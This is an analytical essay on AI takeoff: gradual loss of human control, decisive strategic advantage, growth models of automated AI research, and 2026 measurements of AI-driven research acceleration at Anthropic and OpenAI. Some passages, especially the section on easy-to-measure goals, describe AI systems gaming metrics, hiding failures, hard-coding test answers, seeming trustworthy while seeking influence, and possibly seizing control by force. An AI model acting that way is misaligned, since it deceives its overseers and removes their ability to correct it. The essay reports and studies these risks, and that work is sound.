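Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep spreading one that had no human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile personality called Sydney. People posted the conversations online, and those posts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models behave similarly.

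In the milder outcome, people live comfortably on investments or government payments while AI systems make most of the decisions. In the worse one, AI-run industries outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities, even though the economy is rich. Owning property might not prevent this, despite Hanson's hope that people could retire on their savings. Beren Millidge points out that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution, despite starting from a strong position.

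### Goals that are easy to measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described how a fairly gradual takeoff could go wrong if researchers failed to solve alignment. Machine learning works best when results are quick to measure, because a system can try many strategies and keep whatever works. It is easier to measure whether an advertisement persuaded a voter than whether it helped the voter find out what was true. People would therefore give AI systems measurable goals as substitutes for what people wanted.

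Suppose a city tells an AI system to reduce reported crime. At first the system prevents crimes. Later it finds that it can also lower the figure by discouraging complaints and hiding police failures. People notice and choose a better measure, which works for a while. But as the systems become more complicated, people need other AI systems to find faults and design corrections, and those systems also pursue measurable goals. Eventually people cannot tell which reports to trust, and many systems resist large reforms that would obstruct their goals.

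Christiano thought this slow decline could end abruptly. Training might produce some systems that seek influence for themselves, though he did not know how often. Like the deceptive AI that MIRI describes, these systems would pass tests, and rewarding them for seeming trustworthy would only encourage them to seem so. During a war or a serious cyberattack, some automated systems might fail and set off failures in others. If people had become too dependent on automation to recover, the influence-seeking systems would no longer gain by cooperating. One commenter stressed that this could include robot armies taking control by force, which is easy to miss because of the post's quiet tone.

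The cheating Christiano sees in today's models is a small version of this problem. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives examples such as writing the expected test answers into a program. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe problem, a risk of giving users false beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

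But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received more approval than average. A company that trained its models to win approval could therefore make the problem worse. Some users also regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written for them. This evidence supports Christiano's claim that a convenient measure can diverge from people's interests. Because Sharma and colleagues studied individual conversations, it offers little insight into whether whole institutions will escape correction.

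### How a small lead could become decisive

A soft takeoff might also leave one project in control. Bostrom calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage." In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's picture of an Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, but still gave a more than 30% chance that one AI project would become able to take over the world.

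Kokotajlo's argument starts from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought a great power 30 years ahead of all the others could have conquered the world. If progress were ten times as fast, a three-year lead would give the same advantage. If it were 100 times as fast, a lead of less than four months would be enough.

The leader would not need to make more discoveries than the rest of the world combined, because it could use everyone's published ideas while keeping its own secret. Spies might not have time to close the gap. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, yet it built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States.

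Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this argument, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. Faster progress also helps rivals catch up. Suppose rivals gain 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 secret ones, a lead of three years. If everyone's research becomes ten times as fast, rivals gain 1,000 ideas a year and close the same gap in less than four months. The leader's lead therefore shrinks by the same factor as the lead needed for domination.

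A project that made all its progress in secret could keep its lead in time. Kokotajlo compares such a project to the first of two identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas came from public research, its lead in time would shrink dramatically. He concludes that a decisive advantage is less likely when progress is spread across many projects.

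He still thought a single company that did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. The company might not have to fight a government, because it could gain control of one through AI-assisted lobbying. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could.

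Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* gives a newer version of this argument, based on economic growth. Two countries that grow at the same constant rate keep their relative sizes, but after AGI, growth might keep speeding up. Suppose a rival follows the leader's path one year behind. If the leader's output doubles every three months for a year, it becomes 16 times as large as the rival's. For the leader to produce 99% of their combined output, its output would have to double about every eight weeks. Forethought notes that a country could gain a decisive advantage this way without attacking anyone, though it would have to try hard to outgrow the world.

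Rivals could still copy the leader's technology, but a commenter in the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks would become rare once AI systems did the research, since no person would know the secrets. The commenter's scenario also requires that the leader have a sizable head start and face no attack or severe trade embargo. These conditions would be hard to meet, because other countries would have strong reasons to intervene.

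### Could people stop a slow change?

A change that takes decades leaves time for elections, strikes and new laws. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that makes the problem worse but almost none that would slow it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than those workers were. Countries also differ in how they regulate technology and protect workers, so Jedlička doubts they would all lose control in the same way.

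One reply is that people may not notice the danger in time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people could fail to notice small losses of human control until they had already given up their authority. Christiano expected real disagreement about whether anything was wrong, because people would get richer for a while.

Another reply is that a country which limits AI may fall behind economically and militarily. The most powerful countries could then be those whose citizens have the least influence.

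If governments redistribute wealth by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, people can still buy what they need. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that this also makes citizens more politically vulnerable, because they then depend on a government they once funded.

Jedlička is right that people are likely to resist, but resistance does not always succeed. He acknowledges that the effect of the early machine-breakers was often short-lived. Strikes also work best while employers need the strikers. Resistance to AI would therefore be most likely to succeed early, when the harm was still small and the benefits were obvious. Jedlička does not find resistance entirely reassuring either, because he thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause a major social conflict before the technology arrives.

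### Keeping people necessary and power divided

This view favors measures that keep people economically and politically necessary. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue to subsidize human work in important sectors. Governments could also require that laws remain understandable to people, develop AI delegates to represent citizens' interests, and track AI's share of GDP and of major corporate decisions. Many of these measures would reduce profits or efficiency, so companies and countries would be tempted to evade them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore see limits on AI's influence as mostly temporary measures that need international cooperation.

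Checks on concentrated power are the natural response to the danger of a decisive lead. Governments could require companies to publish their research methods, as Plan A proposes, so that no project could accumulate a large store of secret ideas. However, more developers at the frontier could increase the pressure to build systems carelessly. A policy that divides power therefore also needs safety rules that every developer must follow.

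Aligning each AI system separately would not solve these problems. Suppose 1,000 companies have AI systems that faithfully follow their owners' instructions to increase profits. Each system replaces workers and lobbies for lower taxes. Together they deprive people of wages and weaken the government that might have supported them, even though every system obeyed its owner. Christiano thinks aligned AI could help people address problems like this. But the owners would have to use it for that purpose, and competition would still reward those who did not. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for keeping a whole society of people and AI systems aligned with human interests.

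## Whether AI research done by AI can keep accelerating itself

Much of the disagreement among the four views is about what happens once AI systems do most AI research. Each improvement would enlarge the workforce that looks for the next one, but the next one might be harder to find. Good assumed the first effect would be stronger. Economists have since put both effects into one equation, and researchers have tried to measure which is larger.

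### The growth model

The equation comes from a 1995 paper on economic growth by Charles Jones. Ord gives it in this form:

Rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

For AI research, A is the efficiency of the software, or how much useful work developers get from a given amount of computing power. L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is the productivity of each. λ (lambda) is at most 1 in Jones's model, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.7 times as fast. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate of A halves each time A quadruples.

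Growth therefore slows down unless the number of researchers rises. Jones suggested that technology had kept growing exponentially because the population had grown too. AI could take over this role. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of research labor is the computing power they run on, C, multiplied by A, since more efficient software lets the same chips run more researchers. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

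Rate of progress = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed because new chip factories and data centers take years to build, the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is less than β.

Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, while Chan and colleagues use it for the ratio λ ÷ β, which they call the returns to research effort. If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, the exponent is 1.25 and the ratio is 1.5. Both numbers are above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, so either one shows whether progress accelerates. From here on, r means the ratio.

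The table shows what the equation implies if efficiency initially grows sixfold a year, close to the recent rate that Chan and colleagues use. The numbers in brackets compare the growth rate with the initial rate.

| Total gain in efficiency | λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 | λ = β | λ = 0.5, β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.0 years (1.8) | 1.3 years (1) | 1.7 years (0.56) |
| 100 times | 1.5 years (3.2) | 2.6 years (1) | 4.8 years (0.32) |
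| 1,000 times | 1.8 years (5.6) | 3.9 years (1) | 10.3 years (0.18) |
| 10,000 times | 2.0 years (10) | 5.1 years (1) | 20.1 years (0.1) |

When λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 19%. Efficiency rises 10,000-fold in about two years, by which time the growth rate is ten times its starting value. With the values of λ and β swapped, the same gain takes twenty years, and the growth rate falls to a tenth of its starting value.

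The automated workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens, or pieces of text, in a day. In one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that would take a person a working day. At that rate, ten trillion tokens a day would match the output of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues think the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power to run than today's.

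Ord points out that the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labor rather than in intelligence. Developers could also make each system more intelligent, so he thinks the equation may understate what is possible. But the equation also leaves out much that could slow progress. Chan and colleagues list four frictions: diminishing returns, limited compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time. The equation includes only diminishing returns.

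### Diminishing returns

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from historical data on three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates, as Chan and colleagues report them, are between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about 1.5 years of full automation.

Chan and colleagues get this result by averaging the estimates for the three subfields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, so the pace has risen tenfold after eight or nine doublings. Progress accelerates faster here than in the table's first example, even though r is slightly lower (about 1.4 rather than 1.5). The ratio r determines only whether progress accelerates, and the rate of acceleration depends on the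 difference between λ and β, which is 0.39 here and 0.25 in the example.

These estimates are very uncertain. Of the three 90% intervals, only the one for language models lies entirely above 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7. A λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it implies that twice as many researchers would make progress more than twice as fast, whereas Jones's model assumes that they get in each other's way. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists estimates by other researchers, including 1.2 for computer vision and 0.83 for computer chess, a value at which automated research would gradually slow down.

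Some of the errors probably make r look too high. AI companies were adding computing power rapidly while they improved their software, so some of the gains attributed to software may also have needed more chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains when developers have a lot of compute than when they have little. Other errors make r look too low, because most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research labor by counting people who had published papers in a field, which misses anyone who contributed from a neighboring one.

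Smith summarizes Garicano and Imas's finding that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, which is good evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. But the equation implies rising costs whenever β is above zero, even if r is 1.5. Improving an AI system makes automated researchers cheaper, but not human ones. Progress that costs people more every year could therefore still accelerate after full automation, unless ideas became harder to find faster than the automated workforce could make up for.

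### Compute and data

Automated AI research needs computing power to test ideas as well as to generate them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If a company has enough chips for a hundred large experiments a month, a million automated researchers could choose better experiments but could not run more of that size.

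In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of labor and compute to estimate how easily AI companies could replace one with the other. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Better algorithms alone do not solve this, because they make experiments and training runs more efficient by the same proportion.

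Nobody knows whether experiments must grow this way. Some findings appear only at large scale, but researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might get better at this. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of how far labor can replace compute range from not at all to a good deal, depending on the assumptions. Both also worked on Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which calls the findings inconclusive.

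Progress in algorithms may also slow if the supply of chips stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues report work by Gundlach and others suggesting that the main stage of training became 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times as efficient for small ones. Much of the past progress may therefore have depended on increasingly large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may instead have looked for algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected to have more compute, and that they might look for different ones if compute were fixed. Past data cannot separate the two explanations well, because training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

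Data could run short as well. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers already get around this by having a model attempt many problems and training it on its successful attempts. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a disagreement about how far this method can go.

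Tom Davidson, who wrote the takeoff speeds report, is optimistic. He argues that AI could learn from far less data, since people do. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, a tiny fraction of what the self-driving car company Waymo needed. Once automated researchers found an equally efficient way to learn, AI could learn new fields mostly from artificial data.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI, replies that many of the skills in AI research have never been recorded. They include judging which experiments are worth running, coordinating dozens of projects and operating huge computing clusters. He imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and describing their work aloud. Even then, he thinks that developers would need months of recordings and that their first attempt to train AI on the recordings would fail. Delays like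 these could lengthen a takeoff by several years.

Reed's argument is strongest for chipmaking and other physical work, which a software explosion would not need at first. AI companies also have unusually good records of their own research. AI research might therefore keep accelerating while a shortage of data holds back most other fields. Cunningham and colleagues consider such narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than broad acceleration. It would appear first in software, mathematics and other areas where a computer can check the answers.

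### Tasks that AI cannot do

If people still have to do part of the research, their part limits the speed of the whole. Computer engineers know this rule as Amdahl's law:

Speed-up = 1 ÷ (human share + AI share ÷ AI speed)

The shares are percentages of the work as it was before automation, and AI speed is how many times as fast as a person the AI does its part. With infinitely fast AI, cutting the human share from 50% to 1% gives a fiftyfold gain, which is the corrected value for the 2014 survey's figure. If the AI were only 100 times as fast as a person, the gain would be about 25-fold.

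The law applies strictly only if research requires every task in fixed proportions. Tadepalli's model allows some substitution, such as running many more analyses to make up for a shortage of human judgment. Under its main assumption about how much substitution is possible, cutting the human share from 50% to 1% raises the limit more than 20,000-fold, compared with fiftyfold under fixed proportions. Research would approach the limit in Tadepalli's model only if automated labor were practically unlimited, but the difference shows how much the result depends on a substitution assumption that nobody has tested well.

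Tadepalli also distinguishes two kinds of improvement that the basic equation combines. Efficiency is the research output per unit of compute on tasks AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. The basic equation treats enough weak researchers as equal to one brilliant one, but Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

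AI progress can keep speeding up without more people or chips only if both efficiency and capability improve. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks, so the automated workforce does not grow. Full automation is unnecessary in this model as long as the share of tasks done by people keeps shrinking fast enough.

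Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. If people do 50% of the work, four doublings would reduce their share to a little over 1%. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, but Tadepalli attributes less than half of that growth to software. Without new chips, four doublings would take about three years at the recent pace of software progress.

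The estimated return on capability is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1 for acceleration, while the return on efficiency is barely above it at 1.07. When Tadepalli varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded the threshold in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to estimate one. A firmer finding is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations, so slow efficiency gains may be a bigger obstacle than tasks that are hard to automate.

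That finding depends on METR's tasks being a good guide to research. The calculation assumes that a model with a ten-hour horizon can do every research task that takes a person less than ten hours. Some short tasks, such as deciding whether a surprising result is worth pursuing, may stay difficult for AI long after it can write a large program. If so, the human share would shrink more slowly than calculated. The calculation also leaves out the compute that experiments need.

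### Processes that take time

Some steps take a long time no matter how many researchers are available. Training a leading model can take three months or more. In the table's first example, efficiency is doubling about every two weeks by the end of the second year, and the equation reaches infinity, at a vertical asymptote, less than three months later. Ord thinks hardly anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. His August 2026 paper shows that, even mathematically, it is less likely than the standard equation suggests.

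He first shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without having an asymptote. If a quantity goes from 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, so that its number of zeros doubles every year, it eventually overtakes every exponential but is still finite on any given date. A continuous equation produces this kind of growth if the rate of progress is proportional to A × log(A). That could happen if A were the number of automated researchers and each became slightly more productive as their number grew. The standard equation excludes this case because it allows only powers of A.

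Ord's more important point is that AI systems improve in rounds, and each round takes time, which he calls the generation time. If rounds can never be shorter than some minimum, only a finite number can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so progress has no vertical asymptote.

An asymptote requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the generation time must shrink toward zero quickly. The speed explosion in the 2014 survey meets this condition because each round takes half as long as the one before. But if the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit, and the first hundred rounds alone take more than five years. The size of the gains matters much less, since they can even shrink from round to round as long as their total grows without limit.

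Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades, and improving the main stage of training takes months. An AI could rewrite the software tools around its own model in seconds, but those gains would soon run out if the model stayed the same.

He therefore expects a possible explosion to have several phases. Progress is exponential at first, at a speed set by human researchers. The growth rate then climbs as AI shortens the rounds, and levels off when they cannot get any shorter. For example, if each round doubles efficiency, and rounds shrink from twelve months to six and then to three, but no further, growth rises from twofold to sixteenfold a year and stays there until progress approaches a ceiling. The ceiling could come from the available data or from the limits of neural networks,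 and it might be far below the highest intelligence physically possible.

Chan and colleagues note that developers can shorten the rounds by repeatedly improving an existing model without retraining it from scratch, or by using more efficient algorithms to reach the same level with less training. But a developer who uses a better algorithm to halve the length of a training run cannot also use it to get a better model from a run of the original length.

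A minimum generation time would rule out infinite growth but not dangerous growth. Ord observes that a constant tenfold speed-up would still produce a decade of progress every year. He also warns that growth rates alone cannot show whether growth is heading towards an asymptote. AI capabilities could grow by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and continue that pattern forever without reaching one. He suggests that governments require AI companies to report their generation times.

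### How strong the loop is now

People still lead most AI research, so the current strength of the feedback loop depends on how much AI improves their work. Cunningham and colleagues ask when the loop would be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for a much stricter condition, in which capabilities reach infinity in a finite time.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. They also assume that research effort and efficiency have both been growing about threefold a year, so effort must double each time efficiency does to keep efficiency growing at the same speed. The loop sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, which is an increase of about 15% per point. For example, Claude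 Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. They start from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. They spread this gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 when the benefit of AI to engineers was still unclear, and Claude Opus 4.8, since sixteen gains of 9% compound to a factor of four. To reach the threshold, research would have had to become about nine times as productive over those 16 points. They consider even the fourfold figure very likely too high.

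The threshold is less certain than the comparison suggests. If efficiency has been growing sixfold a year, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation, and research effort threefold, each unit of effort achieves more. The threshold then falls to just under 10% per point, and the 9% estimate would almost reach it. If research effort has been growing faster than threefold, the threshold rises. That is possible, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

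The 9% is also an average over more than a year of progress. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably increasing, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The newest models could be above the average, so the estimate does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) thinks the loop is much further from sustaining itself and would have to be five to ten times as strong. His two main reasons are diminishing returns and the unreliability of models when they do research without help. OpenAI's models finished only 86% of the tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. By a common rule of thumb based on benchmarks, one of the company's leading models should have succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about four hours, but in OpenAI's own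 research it reached that rate only on tasks of about 15 minutes. Naam also notes that Anthropic's data on its own research showed no tasks that AI had completed entirely by itself.

These failures are stronger evidence against full automation than against a strong loop today. A model that needs help with one task in seven can still save its users a lot of time. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a shortfall of five to ten times would mean that the same 16 points had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, not four times. The two estimates could therefore differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how much AI helps researchers now. Companies could measure this with controlled experiments.

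Crossing the threshold would not guarantee lasting acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of the training process than others, which could produce growth spurts. For example, if the programs that run calculations on a chip are already 50% efficient, AI can at most double their speed. Progress would then slow unless AI also learned to improve the other parts.

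## How much acceleration has been measured

The companies that do AI research hold most of the evidence about how much AI speeds it up. In 2026 Anthropic let outside evaluators examine its internal data, and OpenAI published figures on how its researchers use AI. AI systems at both companies do far more of the research work than they did a year ago. It is harder to show that AI is improving faster as a result, and the evidence is stronger at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

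### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The evaluation organization METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the project and held about 15 interviews. It saw test scores for unreleased models, records of staffing and computing power, and data on how much more efficient Anthropic's training had become. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyze the data.

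METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main measurement compares how fast the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose before and after October 2025. Figures from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) show that the result depends on which models and methods the comparison uses.

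| Calculation | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without its newest internal models | 1.7 times |
| METR's main estimate, with those models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |

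Anthropic made nearly two years of progress in one year, an estimated 1.9 times its old pace. The estimate depends partly on a few models that the public cannot test. Three of them finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer Zvi says that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had not otherwise changed, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

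The lower figure of 1.4 could mean Anthropic's early scores were too low, which would make its later progress look steeper. It could also mean other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, favors an explanation like the first, arguing that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies. A company that is catching up can copy others' ideas, so its progress may slow once it has caught up.

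METR lists reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. The index measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may be improving more slowly at other work. But some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated how much a new model's real-world effects grew. METR's staff disagreed about the evidence, although most of those on the project accepted the estimate of about two.

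### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them.

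Training compute is only part of the computing power that a company uses, because researchers also need compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute to test their ideas. He uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

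Software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

By this formula, labor alone would have to grow about 3.5-fold to double the pace. If compute grew as much as labor, doubling both would be enough. Labor would then account for 55% of the gain, so AI's share would be 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%. Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share falls below half, and says the result does not depend on this formula.

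AI could still be important if Tadepalli is right, since better AI may be the reason the extra compute was worth buying. But an acceleration that needs ever more research compute cannot sustain itself without more chips. Naam cites Garicano and Imas, who similarly find that rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis does not determine how much of it came from AI.

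Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR does. In informal polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity gains don't produce equally large gains for the company.

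Self-reports can also be too high because AI changes which tasks people do. In a survey on AI use in May, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value. Suppose a researcher uses AI to make twenty charts in an hour instead of two days. The work is about 16 times as fast, but if two charts would have been enough, most of that speed has little value. Self-reports can instead be too low if AI makes more valuable tasks possible.

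Controlled experiments avoid relying on people's impressions, but they have become difficult to run. In February, METR (2026) reported on a study in which developers had to do some of their tasks without AI. One developer admitted avoiding tasks that would take AI two hours and a person 20 hours, because having to do one without AI would be too painful. The study therefore tended to miss the tasks AI helped with most, and its estimate of the benefit could be too low.

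### The evidence that Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Their agreement allowed Anthropic to remove any nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on the removed evidence. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal, particularly because much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

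Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and provide "a roadmap for others to go faster." Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and points out that OpenAI has published more detailed data. McCandlish's reason is serious if the acceleration is dangerous, but withholding the details may make the most important claims about AI progress the hardest for outsiders to test.

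An earlier report by Anthropic shows why outside access is useful. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic described the gain from AI as significant but less than twofold in the public version, released in August. In the private version, it put the central estimate just below twofold and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was accurate for that indicator, but a reader could easily have thought the gain was much smaller.

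METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration. On November 10, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

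### Anthropic's own measures

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude wrote 80% of its code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By September the share was above 90%, according to the company's October securities filing.

These percentages measure how much of the code AI writes, not how much faster research has become. If AI writes 90% of a program and a researcher spends as long checking it as they would have spent writing it, the research is no faster. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to estimate how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers from the amount of code the company produces. In one case from the discussion of his estimate, researchers used to spend half their time coding and always need coding and other work in the same proportions. Speeding up coding alone could then at most double the code they produce. A larger increase would suggest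 that AI had sped up the other work too, or that people were producing code they wouldn't have thought worth writing before.

Anthropic also estimates the share of its research and development that Claude leads under human supervision, which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. This measure is more relevant to a takeoff than the share of code, because it includes deciding how to do the work. But the estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, and leading a project with supervision is different from completing it alone. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

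In another of the company's tests, Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Research consists largely of such decisions, so this test measures something that the amount of code doesn't capture. But making a long series of good decisions is much harder than making one. If each decision were independent and had a 64% chance of being right, a series of ten would be free of mistakes only about one time in 90.

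### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) says the company has reached its goal of building an automated "research intern," a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. In mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organization worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, the agents worked fewer total hours than the people did.

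The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI warns that its computing power had also grown, so agents may not be the main cause. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with technical problems saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them, which also suggests that agents were useful.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 18, subtitled "The jagged frontier," estimates how often agents complete tasks without help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour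 research tasks* reports that agents did better at communication and analysis than at building research infrastructure.

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they learned to keep the hardest work for themselves, the success rate would rise even if the models stayed the same. If they gave agents more ambitious tasks, the success rate would understate the models' improvement. AI also does some of the measuring. In the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the company sorted tasks by difficulty using an estimate of how long each would have taken a person.

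*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers mostly credited people with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some specialists in the main stage of training said they had developed ideas with the company's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Another thought people were still better at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not confident that this would last.

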